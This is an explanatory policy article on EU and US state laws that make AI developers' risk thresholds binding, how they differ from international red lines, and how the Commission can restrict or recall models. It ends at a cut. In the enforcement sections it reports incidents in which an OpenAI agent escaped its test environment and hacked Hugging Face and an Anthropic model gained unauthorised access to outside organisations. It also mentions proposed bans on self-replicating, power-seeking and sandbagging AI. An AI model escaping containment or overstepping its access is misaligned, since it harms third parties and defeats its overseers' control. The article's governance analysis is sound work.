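# National laws that turn AI developers' own risk thresholds into legal duties, and their relation to international red lines

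## Risk thresholds, red lines and the difference between them

A few companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some may become able to help a user build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and some may act in ways their developers cannot control. In 2023 developers began to manage these dangers with risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer must take stated measures. Thresholds were voluntary at first, but since 2025 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have made them a legal duty for the largest developers.

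Over the same period, a coalition of scientists, former politicians and campaign groups has asked governments for international red lines. A red line is an AI behaviour or use that a rule forbids outright, whatever safeguards the developer offers. Headline writers and some experts use "red line" and "risk threshold" interchangeably. This is misleading, because a law can require a company to have thresholds and still permit every model it wants to build.

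### The terms, with an example of each

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, set a fairly precise risk threshold in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and keep running on its own. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate across a list of test tasks. The company also had to count abilities that further tuning could bring out for less than 1% of the cost of training.

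At level 3, Anthropic had to take stronger measures. It had to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them. According to its announcement, it also promised not to release such a model if expert testers attacking it found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. The company could go ahead once those measures were in place.

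A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, counted in arithmetical operations, above which a law applies to a model. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois use 10^26 operations. Exceeding that number brings a model's developer under the law but does not show that the model is dangerous. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), some experts liked compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them, while others objected that companies can game them and that they may soon stop working. Both groups widely agreed that nobody should use training compute alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks.

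One example of a red line is a rule that no state may give an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision, but in a political understanding, not a treaty. Such a rule has no exception for a carefully tested or well-secured launch system. It is the same kind of rule as the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines. The parties to those treaties decided that some risks are intolerable in themselves, an approach that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) contrasts with "managed mitigation".

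### From company policy to the Seoul commitments

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, came up with the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one. The best-known promise in Anthropic's 2023 policy was to pause, by not scaling up its models or by delaying their release, if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to make them safe. Anthropic distinguished this pause from a prohibition. "Our goal is not to prohibit development of these models", it wrote, and it described the pause as temporary and as an incentive to solve the safety problems so that the next round of training could begin.

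The policy also allowed thresholds to move. Anthropic measured danger against what people could do without advanced AI, so a model could drop back to a lower level if, say, defences against biological attack improved. To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic did not let a model drop back merely because a competitor had released something equally dangerous. Anthropic's board could also change the policy after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's own governance. The company has since made changes, beginning with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

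OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote policies of their own. METR, an evaluation group, compared the three policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that each included conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards proved insufficient.

The British and South Korean governments then turned this practice of a few companies into a common pledge. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had accepted, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 participating organisations. The full text is reproduced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Two of its promises concern risk thresholds. Each company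 would set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

It helps to write the rule schematically. Let *r* be the risk that a model would pose without safeguards, *m* the amount by which the developer's safeguards reduce it, and *T* the threshold. The company may continue as long as

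*r* − *m* < *T*,

and it must give up the model only if no available *m* is large enough. The company chooses *T*. It also estimates *r* and *m*, perhaps with outside help. Of course nobody measures these quantities on a common scale, and the signatories left themselves free to express thresholds through capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the resulting definitions as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A company that works with words such as "severe" has room for judgement in every term of the inequality. In a red line, by contrast, *m* does not appear at all.

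On the second day of the summit, ministers from 27 nations and the European Union also agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these would include a common view of when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations". Such a threshold marks the point at which a model needs safeguards, and a government could set it very strictly without forbidding anything to a developer who has them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* nonetheless had a headline about nations that would "set red lines on AI risk".

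### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly in New York, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have them operational by then "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. More than 200 people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. They included senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the companies' chief executives. The campaign now lists over 300 prominent signatories.

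No binding international agreement sets red lines for AI. In late November 2026, the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, has binding rules on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not regulate the technology itself.

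The signatories of the Global Call did not settle what the red lines should be. Its organisers give examples but endorse none of them, and leave the drafting to scientists and diplomats. They report that the same six subjects came up in every workshop they held: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety had been more specific in March 2024, when they issued the statement recorded in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024). According to Transformer's summary, it called for a ban on AI systems that copy themselves autonomously, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or deliberately underperform on tests.

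Agreement on subjects falls far short of agreement on rules, and existing national law has few rules on catastrophic risks to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only one prohibition concerning weapons of mass destruction in its sample, and none on offensive cyber capability. It also notes that the middle powers' own rules do not follow the pattern of the international debate, which centres on capabilities and on requiring a developer to prove before release that its model lacks a given dangerous one.

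The campaign sometimes blurs the distinction between a threshold and a red line. Its organisers write that companies have begun to put red lines into practice in their safety frameworks, and they quote OpenAI's undertaking to halt further development of models with critical cyber capabilities. But OpenAI undertook to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, which makes the commitment a threshold with a strong consequence rather than a red line. Some of the campaign's own examples are also conditional. One would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, which seems to leave a controlled release lawful.

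Suppose that a model, with its safeguards removed, could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Its developer adds filters that block nearly all such requests. Under a threshold, the filters count, and the developer may release the model if it judges them good enough. Under a prohibition on AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", another of the campaign's examples, the outcome depends on what "systems" covers. If it means the model as trained, the filters are irrelevant and the release is illegal. If it means the product that people use, good filters take it outside the ban, and the developer again has to argue about the size of *m*. A prohibition called a "red line" therefore works as one only if its drafters attach it to something that the developer's mitigations cannot change.

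Red lines are hard to draft. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about red lines for AI systems that conduct AI research, and they raised what the study calls a specification problem. A precise line, such as a score on a particular test, stops tracking the danger that prompted it, while a line defined by the danger itself is too vague to enforce. Some also feared that an early line would block useful work. One former laboratory researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The specification problem also affects thresholds, since they rest on the same tests. But a threshold set too low usually just leads a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, and one set too high to omit necessary ones, whereas a badly placed red line can ban a harmless model altogether.

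### Four questions to ask of any rule

Many kinds of law can fall between a company's promise and an international ban. Four questions help to classify them: who sets the line, what the rule forbids, who can order a stop, and whom the rule binds. Each question needs its own answer because a legislature can combine the answers in different ways. For example, it might let each company choose its own thresholds but still give a regulator the power to withdraw a model.

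Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate". Its thresholds should also align with international agreements to which that government is a party, so an agreement on red lines would immediately give companies based in the participating countries a standard to align with. The commitments forbid a company to proceed only when it judges that safeguards cannot bring the risk below the threshold, and they give nobody outside the company the power to order a stop. The signatories promised to publish how they carry out the commitments, but they may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Companies hold themselves accountable for keeping these promises through internal governance.

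The commitments are voluntary, so they bind no one in law, and each company's approach may "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly. Their reach is nonetheless unusual, because companies from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates accepted the same text on the same day, without needing parliamentary ratification.

A hypothetical treaty modelled on the Global Call's proposal would contain a list of prohibitions, verification methods that auditors can check, and an independent oversight body appointed by the parties. States would negotiate where to set the line. The treaty would forbid the listed behaviours and uses, and if its drafters had avoided the problem described above, a developer could not avoid the prohibitions by pointing to its safeguards.

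The campaign suggests an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but this body's task would be verification. National governments would license advanced systems, require audits and punish violations, so an order to halt would come from a national authority even under a treaty. A state whose law contained no such power would have to create it before it could comply with the treaty.

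The treaty would bind the states that joined it and, through their domestic law, the companies under their jurisdiction. Transformer judged at the launch of the Global Call that American opposition made concrete results unlikely. Nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories have their headquarters in the United States. If the United States stayed out of the treaty, those nine companies could still train models there that the treaty forbids, though member states could keep those models out of their own markets.

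## The EU Code of Practice: developers must state which risks they accept

With a code of practice published in July 2025, the European Union gave legal backing to a practice that the Seoul signatories had only promised to follow. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many kinds of AI, and its chapter on general-purpose models requires the developers of the most capable ones to reduce large-scale risks but sets no risk thresholds. The code leaves the thresholds to the developers. Each developer that signs it must write down which risks it accepts, and may go ahead with a model only if the risks stay within that limit.

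### From a number of operations to a code

Article 51 determines which models fall under the strictest rules. These are models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model below that threshold in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can change the threshold as chips and algorithms improve.

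The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk means large-scale harm that can arise from the most capable models, for example to public health, public security or fundamental rights. The experts who drafted the safety part of the Code gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations can still contest the label, but must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

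Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, extends the second duty to risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. But it does not define how much mitigation is enough, so someone who read only the Act could not tell whether a model that helps one novice in a thousand to build a weapon is lawful.

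Article 56 provides for codes of practice to settle such details. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, encourages their drafting and judges, together with a board of the member states, whether they cover the duties adequately. Both bodies endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025, one day before Article 55 began to apply. Developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard replaces it. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, fine companies and recall models began. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this first year as a grace period.

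The Commission can find that a developer has broken the AI Act even if it accepts that the developer has fully followed the Code. Article 55 of the Act reserves the presumption of compliance for developers who follow a European standard, and the Code's own statement of objectives denies that adherence is conclusive evidence of compliance. *AI Act*, by the law firm UGGC Avocats, therefore overstates the protection that signing gives when it says that signatories should enjoy this presumption.

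### How the drafters arrived at the text

The mixture of binding duty and voluntary code seems to go back to November 2023, when the French, German and Italian governments opposed untested rules for these models and proposed mandatory self-regulation instead. The final Act has elements of both binding rules and self-regulation. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code, which fills in the details. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and the developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The experts did not need the participants' consent to any provision, but a code that no developer would sign would have been of little use.

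Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the part that covers risk thresholds. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) already applied its safety section only to developers of models with systemic risk, as the final Code does. The drafters then mainly condensed the section, from 16 commitments on safety and security to ten.

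Two templates by METR suggest how the emphasis shifted between the third draft of the Code and the final text. METR wrote them to show developers what a compliant safety framework might look like. Its summary of the template based on the third draft opens with "known unacceptable risks" and lists four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The August 2025 version, based on the final text, opens with a process in which the developer identifies risks, analyses them and determines whether they are acceptable. This is indirect evidence, since METR did not vouch for the legal compliance of either template. The change is also smaller than the headings suggest, because the earlier template already included a section on risk acceptance.

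### The risks that every signatory must assess

The final Code kept the same four subjects and calls them "specified systemic risks". A signatory must assess all four for every model in the class, even if it considers one of them far-fetched.

The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is that a model enables such attacks or accidents, for instance by making attacks significantly easier for malicious actors. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

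These four are also among the Global Call's six recurring subjects. The other two, lethal autonomous weapons and children's safety, are not on the compulsory list. But signatories must also look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the Code's examples include child sexual abuse material, major accidents, concentration of power and the welfare of animals. The diplomats who want red lines and the experts who wrote the Code therefore largely agree on which risks matter, but they differ over what the law should do about them, because the Code forbids none of these capabilities.

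### Commitment 4: tiers, a margin and a decision

Commitment 4 contains the Code's version of a risk threshold. Measure 4.1 requires each signatory to describe and justify its systemic risk acceptance criteria, the rules by which it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include tiers of increasing danger. For any other risk, the developer may choose a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

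The developer must define each tier in terms of what the model can do, and may add other criteria, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached, so that the developer has decided in advance what would count as a more dangerous model. The developer must also outline the safeguards each tier would need. It must estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, either as a range of dates or as a probability distribution.

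Reaching a tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. As under the Seoul commitments, the developer may subtract the effect of its safeguards, *m*, from the risk, but the Code adds a safety margin *s*:

*r* − *m* + *s* < *T*

The margin must reflect three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because users connect it to better tools. The tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities. Attackers may get around the safeguards. The developer applies the rule to each risk separately and then to the overall risk, so a model could pass on all four subjects and still fail overall.

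The tiers must be measurable, but the risk estimate need not be a number. Samwald and colleagues allow a score such as "moderate" or "critical", or a table that combines "unlikely" with "high". But they require the developer to compare the risk from the fully capable model with the risk when safeguards are in place. The developer in effect reports both *r* and *r* − *m*, even if only in words, so a regulator can see how much of the safety claim depends on the safeguards.

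Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing a model, placing it on the market or using it only if the signatory has determined that the risks are acceptable. Use includes the developer's own use, so the rule also applies to a dangerous model kept inside the company. This goes further than a condition on public release, which would leave the developer free to use the model internally.

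If the risks are not acceptable, or the developer can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. An unacceptable risk therefore leads to another assessment rather than a prohibition, although a developer whose safeguards are never sufficient must keep the model off the market permanently.

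### A worked example

Suppose that a developer measures cyber offence with a set of simulated attacks on company networks, and scores a model by the share of attacks that it completes without human help. The test, the figures and the safeguards here are invented, since the Code prescribes none of them. The developer's framework sets two tiers:

| Score | Tier | Safeguards that the framework requires |
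|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | None | Routine monitoring for misuse |
| 30% to 59% | Tier 1 | Filters that block requests for help with attacks; protection of the weights against criminal groups |
| 60% or more | Tier 2 | Access for vetted security companies only; much stronger protection of the weights |

The framework treats the cyber risk as acceptable if the safeguards for the model's tier are in place and have withstood attempts to break them. It also sets a margin of 10 points, because earlier models gained up to 6 points after release as users built better tools for them, and outside testers have obtained scores up to 4 points higher than the company's own staff.

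A new model scores 53%. That score alone would put it in tier 1, for which the company has safeguards ready. But the framework requires the company to add the 10-point margin, which brings the score to 63%, so it must treat the model as tier 2. The company does not yet have the tier 2 safeguards, so it cannot determine that the risk is acceptable, and under Measure 4.2 it may not release the model to the public as planned.

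The company could wait, or it could retrain the model to be worse at attacks and test it again. Suppose it instead limits access to 40 vetted security companies, moves the weights to better protected servers, and repeats the assessment. The model's abilities have not changed, so it still scores 53% and remains in tier 2, but *m* has changed. If the new safeguards hold up under testing, and the model also passes on the other risks and on the overall risk, the company may proceed with the restricted release.

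By the day it releases a model, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it used and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for finding the risks acceptable. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model in either case.

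Six months later, a new set of tools raises the model's score to 61%. The model is now in the framework's highest tier, so the company has to write a tier 3.

The decision depended on the size of the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the company would have reached 58%, and it could have released the model to everyone with filters alone. Nothing in the Code requires a margin of 10 points rather than 5, and the company would only have had to explain why 5 points were "appropriate for the systemic risk".

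### Who signed and what the others must do

Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission web page, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including those five and Anthropic. The page gives no reason for the lower number. Many of the signatories are small firms that may never train a model with systemic risk, so whether the leading developers have signed matters more than how many companies have.

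Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules, but Commitment 4 applies to it in full.

Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July 2025, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was heading in the wrong direction on AI. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Zhipu.ai, another Seoul signatory, is not on it either. Meta did sign a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission.

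Meta's refusal does not release it from Article 55. Publishing a model's weights would not do so either, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the systemic-risk duties also cover open-source models. A developer that has not signed the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects the developer to explain why these measures are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code. The AI Office may also make more requests for information and for access to the developer's models, because it will know less about how the developer works.

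In practice, the Code is also the benchmark for developers that reject it. Meta does not have to write tiers or a safety margin, but it would have to persuade the Commission that its alternative reduces systemic risk adequately, and comparing that alternative with the tiers is the obvious place to start. This may be what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, meant by calling the chapter a minimum standard. CSET also thought the chapter might shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

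The signatories have a reason to advertise their compliance. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the Code.

### Can a developer move its own line?

One objection is that developers still choose how much risk to accept. A company that writes the risk tiers, designs the tests and sets the safety margin can write a framework that all its planned models will pass, and the law then requires it to keep commitments it wrote itself.

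The Code sets no ceiling for any of the four risks, whether as a probability, a number of deaths or a test score. It requires tiers to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It also requires a tier that the model has not reached. This does not set a ceiling either, because a developer can keep adding a new tier each time a model reaches the highest one, provided that it can describe safeguards for the new tier.

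The Code comes closest to setting a common level of acceptable risk in its treatment of older models. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a "safe reference model" if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. New models that are no more capable, and no riskier in other respects, then face lighter requirements. The Code thus uses older models as a benchmark in place of a judgement about acceptable risk. This benchmark only covers models that lag behind the frontier, so it does not help to decide whether a more capable model is too dangerous.

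The Code does not freeze the limit a company names, so the company could still adjust it after seeing how a model performs. This weakens a possible defence of the arrangement, which is that when the limit is set matters more than who sets it. That defence would be good if companies had to keep the limits they named before they knew the results.

The Code requires a signatory to confirm its framework, meaning that the framework has passed the company's internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. For a model that takes months to train, the four-week limit will probably expire first, when the developer has few test results from the finished model.

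But Measure 1.3 lets signatories update their frameworks "as appropriate" and does not rule out updates in the weeks before a launch. Signatories must explain what changed and why in a changelog, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of its confirmation. In the example above, the company could cut its margin from 10 points to 5 on a Monday, release the model on Tuesday and deliver the revised framework the following Monday. The Code does not expressly apply the two-week deadline to updates. The AI Office could argue that the deadline still covers them, because every measure must be interpreted in light of the Code's aim of reducing systemic risk.

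The reply therefore holds only in a weaker form. A company can change a level at launch even if it fixed that level beforehand, but it cannot hide the change from the regulator, because the Model Report must justify the margin by the day of release and the changelog must account for the difference. An official who reads both will see that the company halved its margin just after a model had failed the old one. The company's earlier forecast of when it would reach a higher tier also makes a sudden revision harder to explain as routine. Outsiders will find the change harder to notice, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

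A signatory can also withdraw from the Code at any time, which would end its commitment to tiers but not its duties under Article 55. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and could propose an update with common tiers written by experts instead of companies. Existing signatories would be invited to sign the update but could decline, which limits what the EU can do through later versions.

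The Commission does not have to accept the risk tiers a developer chooses. Article 55 makes mitigating systemic risks a binding duty, so the Commission can find a violation if a company's tiers are too lax to achieve this, even if the company has observed them. To do so, it needs evidence of its own. The Code provides some by requiring Model Reports to include available reports from independent evaluators and random samples of the model's test results. But in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties still depend on the developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims itself, including how much computation a developer has used and how its models scored.

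## The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to act against a developer whose risk tiers it finds too lax. It can demand information, test the model, request that the developer restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine. These powers are separate from the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, which cover particular uses of AI.

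### From a first question to a recall

The company in the earlier example cut its safety margin from 10 points to 5 so it could release a model to everyone. An official in the AI Office might read the changelog and doubt the company's reasons.

The Commission can start with a request for information, which takes hardly any evidence. It may ask for whatever is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to its own *Article 91*. The AI Office may, but need not, first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company. The Act's scientific panel can ask for a request, and complaints about a model's developer from businesses that build products on the model can also prompt one, as Mondaq's *The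 European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

If the answers to a request for information are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting the board of member states. Article 92 of the EU AI Act also allows an evaluation without an earlier request to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

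The procedural rules for evaluations, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let officials ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot track what they do with the model. In the example, the AI Office could repeat the simulated attacks with better tools and check whether the model's score rises above 60%.

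The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests, but it must take into account any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could limit its choice of experts, because few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), and some of them probably have such contracts.

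*Article 93* then lets the Commission request measures "where necessary and appropriate". It may ask a developer to comply with its duties on matters such as documentation and copyright, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request the reduction of a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The article sets no such condition for a recall, even though it is the most drastic measure. In practice the Commission would probably still evaluate the model first, because it might have to convince a court that the recall was necessary.

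A developer can offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. The company in the example might offer to restore its 10-point margin. The margin would then be a legal obligation, so the company could no longer lower it with an entry in its changelog, which the Code otherwise allows.

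### Whether a "request" binds

The Commission can fine a developer that declines its request. Article 101 covers developers that intentionally or negligently fail to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, break the Act's rules, withhold information or refuse access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. His lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access appears to be a mistake, because Mondaq gives 3% and Article 101 sets a single maximum for all these breaches.

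A request is therefore binding in that ignoring it is a punishable breach. But Article 93 applies only to the EU market and does not let the Commission switch a model off, so a recall depends on the developer carrying it out.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The developer receives the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file in confidence. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

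The 21 days apply to fines. For other measures, Article 94 uses a rule from the EU's general market surveillance law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

In urgent cases, the procedural rules allow the European Commission to "order" interim measures. It may keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, which means that evidence points to a breach but a full investigation has not yet confirmed it.

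The Commission could use this power to stop a release within days, but a court might strike the power down if a developer challenged it. The Commission itself issued the rules that set out the power, under two provisions of the Act that authorise it to settle the details of evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that these provisions do not authorise the Commission to give itself a power as significant as blocking a release.

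### Enforcement since August 2026

Incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission a reason to restrict or withdraw models before it had the power to do so. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express).

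The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late, but describes their content in more detail. In one set, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Most of the requests therefore seem to have been about copyright and transparency, not catastrophic risks.

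In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, and noted that the Commission could restrict or recall those models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' claims.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic public on 14 October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of the report. On 25 November, the European Commission confirmed in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that it had asked the companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they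 had changed as a result. The scientific panel had contributed questions. The announcement mentions no evaluation, recall or fine.

Nearly four months after its powers took effect, the Commission still appeared to be at the stage of asking questions. This does not necessarily mean it was reluctant to act. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened early proceedings against X, TikTok and others but fined none of them in the first year.

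A shortage of staff may be a bigger obstacle. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. A report by Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but they advise the AI Office and do not replace its staff.

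### Models that stay inside the company

A recall is of little use against a model that a developer keeps to itself, and the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests, before any customer was involved. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A developer that gives a model only to its own researchers has not supplied it to anyone else, so the Commission would have to rely on its powers to demand information, evaluate the model and request mitigation.

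Lawyers dispute whether even these powers apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot regulate testing at all. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico, this broad reading could lead to the first legal battles over the Act.

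Developers may find the official's reading too broad, but it is also rather narrow as a safety rule, because the law would apply only after containment has failed. A developer with a badly secured test environment would have no obligations to the Commission until a model escaped.

The Commission could argue that its power applies before release, because the duty in Article 55 to mitigate risks from development would achieve little if it began only on the day of release. The research exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might include a test in which an agent can reach the open internet. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* points out, in a discussion of healthcare, that the Act leaves the meaning of "real-world conditions" partly unclear.

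Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports both sides. It excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to apply their risk acceptance criteria to internal use as well. If the courts accept the lawyers' reading of the exemption, the Commission may be unable to enforce this promise for a model that never reaches the market.

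### Article 5: banned whatever the safeguards

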